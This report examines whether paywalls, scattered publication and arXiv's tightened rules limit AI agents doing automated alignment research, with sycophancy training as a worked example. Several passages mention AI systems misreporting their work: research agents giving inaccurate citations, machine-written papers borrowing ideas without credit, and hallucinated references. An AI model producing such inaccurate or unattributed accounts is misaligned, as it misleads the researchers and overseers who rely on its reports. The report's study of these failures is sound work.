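# Access to the research literature as a bottleneck for automated alignment research

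## What automated alignment research needs from published work

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers measure how often a fault appears in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then change the model's training and measure again. Other work is harder to score, such as judging whether a large body of test results shows that a new system is safe to release.

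In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of this work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search the web, write and run code, look at the results and choose what to try next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how people and agents could divide the work differently over time, though they doubt that this path leads to trustworthy judgements of safety. At first, people would set the targets and broad directions, and agents would carry out fairly open-ended tasks within them. Later, agents would propose new lines of research and measures of success, and people would judge the output much as a funding body judges the results of a grant.

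Human researchers draw on earlier papers throughout their work, and agents do too. How much an agent needs from them depends on the job.

### An example: a model that agrees with false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe, whether or not it is true. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's Flan-PaLM models for an opinion on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest model disagreed close to 100% of the time. When the prompt presented the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

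Suppose an AAR has to train this habit out of a small model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without making the model worse at anything else. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AARs almost exactly this job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt.

Wei and colleagues had already published a remedy for sycophancy. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as a film review with the label "positive", and turned each one into a true or false claim. They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The right answer depended only on the claim, so a model trained on these prompts could learn that a user's opinion has no bearing on what is true.

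The paper's abstract describes this idea in a couple of sentences and links to code for generating the data. The full text gives the rest of the method. Wei and colleagues first removed every claim that the model got wrong when no user opinion was attached, because a model that cannot answer correctly without the opinion can only learn to guess. They then mixed the new data with ordinary training data at a ratio of five to one and reported results after 1,000 training steps. The full text also reports that the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, ended up agreeing with the false sums every time, and that filtering the data did not help.

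That failure matters for an agent whose target model is a quarter of the size. It may not recur, because a two-billion-parameter model from 2026 may well contain more knowledge than an eight-billion-parameter model from 2022. But the agent can use the warning to decide what to test first, and the warning does not appear in the abstract.

### Where an agent uses earlier work

An agent first needs published work when it chooses a research question. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a research idea into a problem, a gap, a motivation and a method. The gap is a claim that nobody has yet done a certain thing, and an agent cannot support it without knowing what others have done. In the sycophancy example, the agent needs little of this knowledge because a person has already chosen the problem. The need would grow at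 the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, when agents set the research direction themselves.

Next the agent needs a method and its settings. Besides the 2023 remedy, it might find *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model to respond to a question that includes a user's wrong opinion as it does to the plain question. One version, taken from an earlier paper, trains on the text of the model's own answer to the plain question. The other works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts.

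Much of what an agent would need to repeat this work is in the body of the paper. Applying the penalty at every position in the prompt made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues applied it only to the final stretch of text that both prompts share. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.0001 because even small changes to the activations can change a model a great deal. They also compared their approach with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard technique that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO worked extremely well on a two-billion-parameter model but worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger commercial model. The abstract does not mention this comparison, which is probably the paper's most useful finding for someone with a small model to fix.

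Chen and colleagues built this kind of reading into their system. Before any experiment starts, four "librarian" agents search the web, read the papers they find and write a short reproduction guide for each method, covering its objective, steps and settings. AARs can add more guides during a run. One such guide, on how to keep a model from forgetting its general abilities, is based on two preprints (papers posted before or without peer review) and a piece from the company Thinking Machines Lab.

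The agent also has to decide what to measure, because sycophancy covers several behaviors. Wei and colleagues counted how often models agreed with false sums. Irpan and colleagues inserted wrong suggestions into multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues had people rate a chatbot on eight statements after looking at conversations about personal and moral problems, which have no answer key. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) includes a test of whether a model sides with the user against a friend. A model could learn to reject every false sum and still flatter users about their personal conflicts. An agent that picks a benchmark (a standard test with a score) by its name alone may therefore fix a different problem from the one its supervisors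 intended.

Before the agent presents its method as new, it has to check that nobody has already published it. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), searches the web and the scholarly search engine Semantic Scholar and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked for the origins of 50 research documents written by language models and judged that 24% of them paraphrased or substantially borrowed from existing work without credit.

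A novelty check can only catch overlap with the text it is given. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several such checks, giving each one the titles and abstracts of a pool of earlier papers. A check with that input would miss a method that appears only in a paper's appendix. This hardly matters for the sycophancy job, where an old method that works is as good as a new one, but it matters a great deal once agents write papers and claim credit for ideas.

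The last use of published work is in deciding whether to believe the agent's result. Somebody must check whether the improvement is larger than what earlier methods achieved on the same test, and whether the papers the agent cites support what it says about them. The AI Scientist runs 20 rounds of literature search during its write-up and records a reason for each citation, but Lu and colleagues still list inaccurate citations among its common failures. Chen and colleagues require each AAR to write a short paper with at least five references before it trains anything, so that it cannot adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.

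### Five conditions for using a paper

"Access" covers several separate things. An agent can look up a paper and put it to use only if all of these hold:

1. Somebody has published it.
2. The agent can find it.
3. The agent can open its full text.
4. A machine may lawfully process it.
5. The agent's software can read its format.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A company may keep a failed experiment to itself, so outsiders can't get the results through a search engine or a licence. A blog post may be free to read but missing from the scholarly index that an agent searches. A paper in a subscription journal is easy to find, but its full text may be behind a paywall.

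Articles that are free to read may still be hard to collect in bulk for machine processing. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) notes that Frontiers and MDPI, two large publishers whose articles are all or almost all free to read, do not allow complete crawling of their websites, so researchers cannot collect all the articles that way. PubMed Central partly solves this problem for biomedicine by offering a large collection of open-access articles as XML, a format that labels each part of a text for software. No collection of that kind covers all fields.

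A paper's format matters because the equations, tables and settings that an agent most needs to copy exactly are also what software most easily garbles when extracting text from a PDF. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) avoided this problem in *Priced Guidance* by working from papers' LaTeX source, the typesetting code in which authors write equations as plain text. This works only when the source is available.

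All five conditions must hold, so meeting one of them helps only with papers that already meet the other four. For example, making a paper's full text free doesn't help if the agent never finds the paper.

### Looking a paper up and knowing it from training

The agent described so far fetches papers as it works, which is called run-time retrieval. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a common form, in which software finds relevant passages in a store of texts and gives them to the model along with the question. A model can also use knowledge from training, or "parametric memory", which *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as what a model can retrieve from its parameters without an outside source.

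A model can learn about a paper in training even if it cannot later open the paper itself. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), scientific text has become a primary focus of training data. That data may include a preprint of a paywalled article, later papers that summarise it, blog posts that criticise it and code that implements it. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested the idea that models remember best the papers that people discuss most. It quizzed 17 models on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers and compared the scores with citation counts. The correlation was positive but weak, at about 0.15. Most of the questions concerned a paper's identity, so the results are limited evidence of how well models recall technical details such as learning rates.

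Some closed text may enter training directly. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI's newer model recognizes non-public book passages markedly better than its older one, but notes that differences in model size or design could explain this. The evidence concerns books, so assuming the same for journal articles would be a stretch.

Knowledge from training has two weaknesses for research. First, it stops at a cutoff date. In an October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues relied on a Claude model whose training data ended in January, so the model could learn of a paper from that spring only by looking it up. Second, this knowledge is unreliable on obscure work. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a paper's citation count as a proxy for whether a model will recall the reference correctly or make one up, and a young field has many papers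 with few citations.

What an agent learned in training is hard to separate in practice from what it finds by searching. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), live web search made essentially no difference to GPT-5.1's habit of citing work too approvingly. This is indirect evidence, but it fits other evidence that agents rely on what they learned in training even when they can search. An agent without internet access still knows much of the older literature from training, so comparing it with an agent that can search does not measure the value of the literature as a whole. Si and colleagues dealt with a related problem by choosing a model whose training ended before their test papers appeared, and Wen and colleagues screened papers by title for signs that a model had memorised them.

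### Three suspected obstacles and the test for a bottleneck

Three obstacles might keep agents from papers they need. Paywalls block access to the full text of many papers. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes current research agents as relying only on open-access literature, which it puts at 46 to 50% of new papers across all of science. Restrictions on text and data mining, the automated analysis of many texts, can bar agents from copying papers that people may freely read. Relevant work is also hard to find because it is scattered across conferences, preprint servers, company blogs and forums.

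A bottleneck is a limit whose removal would noticeably speed up or improve the whole process if everything else stayed the same. To test whether paywalls are one, researchers could give an agent access to every paywalled paper, keep its model, computing power, benchmarks and human supervisors the same, and see whether its research got better or faster. If the agent could already get the same methods from preprints, its training or trial and error, little would change, and paywalls would be an obstacle but not a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues point to a different limit, describing work against alignment failures as "bottlenecked by human researcher time".

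Limited access to papers can worsen an agent's results even when it barely slows the agent down. Suppose that one round of proposing, training and testing takes an hour, including three minutes to obtain papers. Instant access would save only 5% of the time. But if one of the papers the agent never obtained described the method that works, the final result would suffer, and timing the rounds would not reveal the loss.

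The answer can also change as other limits ease. If faster hardware and better agents cut the remaining 57 minutes to seven, the same three minutes would make up 30% of each round.

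## Where alignment research is published and how much of it is behind a paywall

Very little alignment research is behind a paywall, because most researchers in the field post their work on forums, preprint servers and conference websites where anyone can read the papers. Paywalls are much more common in psychology, economics, engineering and the other fields that alignment researchers borrow from.

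### Forums, preprints and conferences

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected much of the field's writing for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Their corpus included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for researchers, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. Full-length papers were a smaller part, with 707 from arXiv, the preprint server that most computer scientists use, and 372 from elsewhere. Another 1,500 or so items were wiki entries, transcripts of talks and interviews, newsletter summaries and books.

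The figure of 707 is too low. When Kirchner and colleagues extended an older list of arXiv papers by hand, they noticed that the number of papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept growing. They suspected that they had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 papers. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier would rank the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, but the new count suggested that the number of preprints was growing as fast as the number of forum posts.

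Theory and governance work tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on arXiv. An AAR that trains models to behave better therefore depends mostly on preprints, while one working on the conceptual foundations of alignment would depend more on forum posts. Both are free to read. Kirchner and colleagues built the corpus from public text, so it can't show what share of the field is closed. They also mention manuscripts that researchers share semi-publicly and ideas they exchange by instant message, which an agent couldn't get through a journal subscription.

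The main machine-learning conferences have accepted much more alignment work since 2022. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICML and ICLR alone accepted 999, or 8.3% of their papers. From 2019 to 2026, the three conferences accepted 55,794 papers, of which 2,328 were classified as safety papers. A language model did the classification from titles and abstracts, and safety is not clearly separated from neighbouring topics such as fairness.

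The same count was also a small, unplanned test of whether the papers were freely available. The researchers tried to fetch the full texts to find out who had funded and written the papers, and they obtained 954 of the 999 for 2026. They missed the other 45 because the titles had changed between the first and final versions, not because of a paywall.

Conference papers cover some topics much better than others. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 on alignment training, but only nine on control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do). An agent working on control would have to rely on preprints, reports and blog posts.

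The size of the literature also depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, puts the number of AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, based on a deliberately broad definition and a search of a large academic database. The three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers between 2019 and 2023. ETO gives no breakdown by access, but a collection that broad probably includes many more journal articles, and so more paywalled ones, than the work an AAR would normally use.

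### Which venues are free to read

Most of the places where alignment researchers publish formal papers charge readers nothing.

| Venue | Who can read the full text |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Anyone |
| ACL Anthology, the archive of the main language-processing conferences | Anyone |
| AAAI, a general AI conference | Anyone |
| ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and conference papers | Anyone, since January 2026 |
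| IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals and conference papers | Mostly subscribers and buyers, though authors may post their accepted manuscripts |
| Springer, a commercial publisher of journals, books and conference papers | Anyone for open-access work, and subscribers or buyers for the rest |

IEEE and Springer run many hybrid journals, which charge for subscriptions but let authors or their institutions pay to make individual articles free to read. How often this happens depends on who is paying. The *Hybrid Open Access Dashboard* covers 13,019 hybrid journals whose publishers have deals under which libraries pay for open publication. In 2024, 19% of all articles in these journals had an open licence, compared with 56% of those with lead authors in Germany.

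Springer's parent company, Springer Nature, states in its *2025 Open Access Report* that more than half of its primary research was open access by 2024. That figure includes very large, fully open journals such as *Scientific Reports*, so a paper in one of the company's subscription journals is less likely to be free than the figure suggests.

A closed venue matters less if authors also post a preprint, as machine-learning researchers usually do. An agent may then be able to read almost the same paper for free. The preprint may lack corrections made during peer review, which matters if the agent is copying an equation or a setting.

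### The references of one automated alignment study

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AARs trained small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, offers a way to check this on a real project. Its reference list has 66 entries:

- 48 are arXiv preprints. Some of these papers also appeared at conferences, but Chen and colleagues cite the preprint.
- Nine are conference or workshop papers. Five are in the ACL Anthology, two come from ICLR, one from NeurIPS and one from an ACM conference.
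- Eight are web pages or code repositories, including posts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and one post on the Alignment Forum.
- One is a journal article.

The journal article is a 2004 paper by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in the *American Economic Review*. They sent employers made-up résumés and varied whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Chen and colleagues cite it for a test of racial stereotypes in a model's writing, presumably because it supplies suitable names. The *American Economic Review* is a subscription journal, but the National Bureau of Economic Research offers a free 2003 working-paper version.

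So an agent without any subscription could read some version of all 66 works. This is good evidence about projects in which agents adjust small open models and score them on public benchmarks, but a project on how people come to trust a flattering chatbot would probably cite far more journals. The list also reflects what three human authors chose to cite. An audit of the about 1,600 references in the AARs' own short papers would better show what agents use.

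### Why few closed citations do not prove little need

People and agents cite what they can read. If a researcher hits a paywall and uses a free paper instead, only the free paper appears in the reference list. A list with almost no paywalled papers could therefore mean that those papers were useless, or that they were useful but nobody could open them.

If paywalls make researchers less likely to cite a paper, the list understates how much of the useful literature is closed. Counting the economics article as closed, the list has one closed work and 65 open ones. If researchers are equally likely to cite a useful paper whether or not it is free, a rough estimate is that 1.5% of the useful literature is closed. If a paywall makes them four times less likely to cite a paper, there were four useful closed papers for every 65 open ones, or about 6%. If it makes them 20 times less likely, the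 share rises to about 24%. We can't tell from the list alone which estimate is closest.

Studies of citations in other fields give mixed evidence on how strong the effect is. *Open Science, Open Innovation?* (2025) found that 29% of the scientific papers cited in patents were open access, which is 38% more than the share of open papers in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. Inventors may prefer papers that they can open, but open papers may also be newer or closer to industrial use. Inventors also cited many closed papers, but they could have read many of these without paying. When the study included Sci-Hub, a website that distributes papers without publishers' permission, 85% of all the cited papers were available for free. The study does not establish how inventors got the closed papers.

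Scientists' own citations raise similar problems. *Open and impactful academic publishing* (Ciriminna, Li Petri and colleagues, 2025) describes two conflicting results. Stevan Harnad, an early campaigner for open access, and colleagues studied 14 million articles from 1992 to 2003 and found that free articles had 40% more citations in biology and nearly 250% more in physics. A later analysis by Maddi and Sapinho of about 2.5 million articles in fully open journals found no citation advantage, and even a disadvantage, compared with articles that were not open access. Neither result isolates the effect of a paywall, because authors may be keener to post their best papers, and open journals may differ from subscription journals in quality and reputation.

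Harnad told Ciriminna and colleagues that if researchers want a good article, "they will access it any way they can". That is plausible for people, who can log in through a university library, write to the author or ask a colleague. An agent with only a web browser has far fewer options, so the selection effect is probably stronger for agents than for people.

For the study by Chen and colleagues, though, the true share of useful closed work is probably near the low end. One author is at the University of California, Berkeley, and another gives a New York University email address. Both universities subscribe to many journals, so the authors could have opened most closed papers, yet they cited only one journal article. Most likely, the methods they needed came from a field that publishes openly.

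If their librarian agents couldn't open a useful paper, however, all five AARs on that problem would start without it. The AARs could search again later, but they would have little reason to look for a method they had never heard of. A log of papers that agents tried and failed to open would be better evidence of need than any reference list.

### How much of science is closed

Alignment research is unusually open. For science as a whole, 52% of the articles published in 2023 were available only by subscription, according to STM, the trade association of scientific publishers. The software company IntuitionLabs, which took this figure from Ciriminna and colleagues, uses it in *Full-Text Access* (2026) to argue that paywalls are the main barrier for AI research tools.

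STM's *Total View*, the original source, reports that the subscription-only share fell from 70% in 2013 to 52% in 2023. The figure covers journal articles, reviews and conference papers in Scopus, a database that the publisher Elsevier owns. It excludes any item for which Scopus recognises a free version, whether on the publisher's website or in a public archive. The figure is a real measurement, but it covers all subjects together and does not measure alignment research separately.

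It also probably overstates the closed share a little. Many publishers impose an embargo, a period during which authors may not post a free copy, so some papers in the newest year become free later (STM, *Methodology & Notes*). Ciriminna and colleagues give 1.90 million subscription-only items for 2023, but by November 2025 the database had about 1.85 million for that year, according to a reader's comment on The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing.

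The same reader, who monitors open access at Stockholm University, checked a random sample of 91 papers from 2024 that Scopus listed as subscription-only and found that seven (7.7%) were free. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be between about 4% and 15%. An error rate of 7.7% would lower the 52% to 48%, so the overall finding would not change.

A later edition of STM's *Total View* puts the subscription-only share at 54% in 2024, a rise it attributes largely to growing output from countries such as China and India, where open access is less common. STM's *OA DASHBOARD* reports that 50% of 4.2 million items were free in some form in 2025, which leaves about half behind a paywall.

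Other counts differ because they cover different publications. *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), from the US National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES), also uses Scopus but covers only science and engineering. It classes 45% of papers from 2022 as closed and lists no known status for about 7%. Herb's *Open Access Trends in Scholarly Publishing 2015–2024* (2025) uses OpenAlex and classes 41% of articles from 2023 as closed. OpenAlex lists far more articles than Scopus, and probably more small journals that are free to read. Roughly 40% to 55% of recent papers are closed, depending on the database and the year.

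### The fields that alignment borrows from

Alignment researchers take ideas and methods from well beyond machine learning. They use psychology to measure flattery, economics to study discrimination and incentives, neuroscience to think about how networks represent information, and philosophy to work out what it means to follow someone's intentions. The safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, comes from safety engineering.

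Two sources give the share of publications in these fields that is closed. *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024) counts journal papers by field. Herb's *Snapshot 2024* (2025) counts articles and books in four broad domains. Herb collected the data in May 2025, before many embargoes had ended, so the closed shares in the right-hand column should fall somewhat over time.

| Field | Journal papers that are not open access | 2024 publications that are not open access, by domain |
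|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 44% | 48% (life sciences) |
| Psychology | 50% (with psychiatry) | 59% (social sciences) |
| Economics | no figure | 59% (social sciences) |
| Philosophy | no figure | 59% (social sciences) |
| Engineering | 71% | 62% (physical sciences) |
| Computer science | 67% | 62% (physical sciences) |

Almost all alignment research is free to read, although it is largely a branch of computer science, which looks more closed than psychology in the count by field. That count covers journals, while machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences and on arXiv. A field's average can therefore be a poor guide to the papers that a particular project needs. The average for engineering has the same limitation, since no figure exists for safety engineering alone. Safety engineering also relies on technical standards, which bodies such as the International Organization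 for Standardization sell and which article counts leave out.

Free drafts make some of these fields more accessible than the table suggests. Economists have circulated working papers for decades, as the résumé study shows, and psychologists and philosophers have preprint archives. But sharing drafts is less common in these fields than in machine learning, so an agent can't assume that a free draft exists.

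Older work is harder to get. *Discoverability matters* (2026) finds that 66% to 75% of the research articles of all dates in OpenAlex are closed, depending on the domain. An agent that borrows from psychology may well look for a study from the 1970s or 1980s, long before open access became common. It may have learned the main finding in training, but it will usually need the full text for the exact wording of a questionnaire or the details of a procedure.

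## How scattered publication makes alignment research hard to find

Almost all alignment research is free to read, but an agent has to find it first. Papers on arXiv and in conference proceedings are listed in scholarly indexes, the databases behind academic search engines. Many forum and company blog posts are not, so an agent that searches only an index will miss them. An agent that searches the whole web is more likely to find them, but it may struggle to tell which version of a post is current and whether later work supported its claims.

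Authors can solve much of this by posting their work on arXiv. That takes effort, and since October 2025 arXiv has made it harder.

### How a paper enters an index

An index records a paper using an identifier, some metadata and the paper's reference list. The identifier is a code, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), that stays the same if the paper's web address changes. The metadata gives the title, authors, date and subject in a form that software can read. The index matches each entry in the reference list to a paper it already holds. Each match becomes a citation link, which readers can follow back to the paper's sources or forward to later papers that cite it.

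arXiv supplies much of this automatically. Cao's *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025), for example, has an arXiv number, a DOI registered with the agency DataCite, four subject labels and a dated version history. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, authors get the number and DOI only when arXiv announces the paper. If moderators hold a paper for three weeks, it has no arXiv record during that time.

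A forum post usually has a web address and little else that an index can use. Its references are ordinary hyperlinks, which an index may not count as citations. In January 2023, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* said that academics had no easy way to cite posts on the Alignment Forum or on LessWrong, the larger discussion site connected to it. Part of the problem can be fixed with a few lines of hidden code that describe each page, which is how the writer Gwern Branwen got a personal website into Google Scholar. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer later asked for a citation tool on the forums and guessed that the lack of one helps explain why policy reports largely ignore research there.

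### What an agent loses without a record

Most obviously, an agent can miss relevant work entirely. If it searches only a scholarly index to check whether its idea is new, a method already described in a forum post will look new. Some novelty checks compare titles and abstracts, and many forum posts have no abstract.

People have the same problem. A former research consultant, who wrote evidence summaries for government and industry, recalled almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and publication repositories didn't list. Another forum user replied that a web search on an AI safety topic brings up the forums first, and that a web page is easier to search than a PDF. Both can be right because they describe different search tools. The librarian agents in the study by Chen and colleagues search the web, so the second account applies to them. Nobody seems to have measured how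 often agents miss forum posts. Researchers could do this by choosing posts that contain useful methods, giving agents the problems those methods solve, and recording how often the agents find the posts.

An agent could also count one experiment as two independent findings if it doesn't recognise duplicate versions. One piece of research may exist as a forum post, a company blog post, several arXiv versions and a conference paper, sometimes under different titles. Indexes don't always merge these versions successfully, and Branwen has had to merge some Google Scholar entries by hand. Corrections are easier to trace on arXiv, which keeps every version with its date, than on a forum, where the author can change the text in place.

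The third loss is the citation trail. Suppose an agent finds a 2022 post that proposes a way to detect deception in a model, and has to check whether the method works. If the post were a paper, the agent could look up everything that cites it and read the follow-up experiments. Forum readers often point out mistakes in the comments, which most papers don't have. The forums also list other posts that link to the original, but those lists don't cover arXiv, where many of the follow-up experiments would appear.

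### The cost of turning a post into a paper

In 2022, alignment researchers debated on the Alignment Forum whether more posts should go on arXiv. Supporters expected more readers, more citations and clearer credit for having an idea first. A paper on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it) began as a forum post. Other papers cited it seven times in its first year on arXiv and about 50 times after that. Nobody knows how many citations the post alone would have received.

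Estimates of the work involved varied widely. A researcher with 28 papers on arXiv said that submitting a finished paper usually took less than 15 minutes. Another author spent under 20 hours writing a post about why people work on the theory of AI agents, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. The co-author David Manheim added an estimated 20 to 60 hours, so the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post. That comparison leaves out most of the reading and thinking behind the post, which the author had done earlier for another project.

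Manheim thought that some of those hours improved the work by adding text, figures and citations, but that the scholarly tone and the struggle with page margins did not. The figure comes from one log of one paper, although Manheim also estimated that expanding the Goodhart post took about 100 hours. AI tools could now do much of the formatting in minutes, but the substantive additions would still need an author's judgement.

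arXiv may reject even a well-formatted paper. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of how a small network suddenly learns to do arithmetic. arXiv rejected a printout of the post because it was a blog post. Nanda paid about $200 to have it typeset in LaTeX, and arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason, though a moderator reportedly liked the content. arXiv also rejected a PDF of a long series of posts on the safety of brain-like AI, so its author put it on OSF, a general research repository.

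Dan Hendrycks, who has posted many safety papers on arXiv, warned against submitting too much to it. He suggested that a post that took less than about 300 hours of work probably doesn't belong there. By that standard, most forum posts would stay off arXiv, and an agent would still have to search the forums.

### Company blogs

AI companies also publish alignment research on their own websites. Anthropic runs an Alignment Science Blog separate from its main research page, and OpenAI later started an alignment blog. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues appeared on Anthropic's blog. Google DeepMind's safety researchers post most of their informal results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

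When somebody suggested that DeepMind should have a site like the other two, one of its researchers replied that a separate site does little for readers and mainly helps the company's reputation by attaching its brand to the work. The person who suggested it agreed and withdrew the suggestion. Another reader asked OpenAI to copy its posts to the forums, where they would be easier to notice, and an OpenAI researcher promised to do so. Copying helps people who already read the forums, but it creates another version that an agent has to match to the original, and it doesn't give the work a DOI.

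A small data project used a program to measure how much of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned safety. The program collected 86 items from Anthropic, in which the share about safety was falling. A reader then pointed out that it had apparently covered only the main research page and missed the separate alignment blog, and listed 15 missing items, including work on how models pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. The project's author agreed to add the blog in a new version. The missing posts may have created or exaggerated the decline, and an agent that searched only the company's main page could make the same mistake.

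### Why arXiv tightened its rules

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its latest limit. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while other sections roughly doubled.

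These figures don't measure how many of the papers AI wrote. Some of the growth must come from more people working on AI, and from researchers who use AI to do real work faster. NeurIPS (2026) measured AI writing more directly by running a detection model on submissions to its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view. The organisers decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for breaking the track's rules on AI use, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The share may well be lower among experimental papers, which need results as well as arguments.

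Moderators can no longer rely much on appearance to sort these papers. Singh (2025) argues that language models can produce papers that look scholarly, so good presentation is weaker evidence of good work than it was. In 2022, forum users advised each other to copy the layout of a conference paper to get past moderation, which anyone can now do with a prompt.

### Reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped considering review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The notice, *Attention Authors*, describes this as an updated practice. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. 404 Media reported that arXiv was by then receiving hundreds of review articles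 a month.

Of all the recent changes, this one probably matters most for conceptual alignment work. A paper arguing that advanced AI systems would seek power, or that a certain training method is bound to fail, may look like a position paper to a moderator. Joe Carlsmith's well-known report on power-seeking AI reached arXiv before the rule existed, more than a year after it was first published. Today moderators might ask for peer review first. There seems to be no count of alignment papers that arXiv has turned away for this reason, so this effect is inferred from the rule's wording.

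Losing reviews could hurt agents in particular, because a good review gathers the scattered work on a question, including forum posts, into one reference list that an agent can follow. But hundreds of machine-written reviews a month would make the good ones hard to find, and peer review gives an agent some reason to prefer one review to another.

Authors can still publish elsewhere. ICML accepted a position paper by Ball and Hackemann (2026), *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, which argues that governments can use alignment methods for censorship. Stanford Libraries offers Stanford authors a DOI for papers that arXiv no longer takes. The rule may therefore delay or move more papers than it suppresses, but an agent then has more places to search.

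### Endorsement and suspension

Since January 2026, a first-time author has needed more than a university email address to post on arXiv. Most newcomers need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, who confirms that the paper suits the subject area but doesn't have to check that it is correct. *Math Endorsement* describes the automatic route for mathematics, which requires both an institutional email address and an earlier co-authored arXiv paper.

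The 2026 change to arXiv's endorsement rule mostly affects newcomers at universities, who have lost their exemption. People without an academic address generally needed an endorsement already, but independent alignment researchers may now have to compete with these newcomers for endorsers' attention. Those who have worked with a mentor in the field can probably find an endorser, and some established authors offered to help during the 2022 debate. People with no contacts may be unable to post on arXiv at all. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a provisional route in which arXiv would review such people's papers itself, and reports that arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how many useful papers the rule keeps out.

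In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. All co-authors normally share responsibility. Some suspended authors must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

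For automated alignment research, this rule is a reason to check references carefully. arXiv doesn't let AI tools be authors, so the people who submit an agent's paper risk the penalty. Agents that read the literature should benefit, since an invented reference sends them looking for evidence that doesn't exist. How much they benefit depends on enforcement, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes an expert who doubts that arXiv can police so many papers.

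### Two submissions a month

From 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers to arXiv per calendar month, with at most three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns.

The moderators defend the limit on the grounds that volunteer time is scarce. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of that time. As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

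Avasthi (2026), a biologist who campaigns for open science, objects to arXiv's submission limit, arguing that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should act against them. An organised paper mill can rotate its submitters, while a student posting several thesis chapters has to wait. Avasthi also thinks preprint servers exist for small and unfinished results, including failures, and proposes checking where a paper came from instead. Submissions linked to data, code and a record of what AI tools did would move quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) accepts the reason for the limit but expects large collaborations to get around it by sharing out the submissions.

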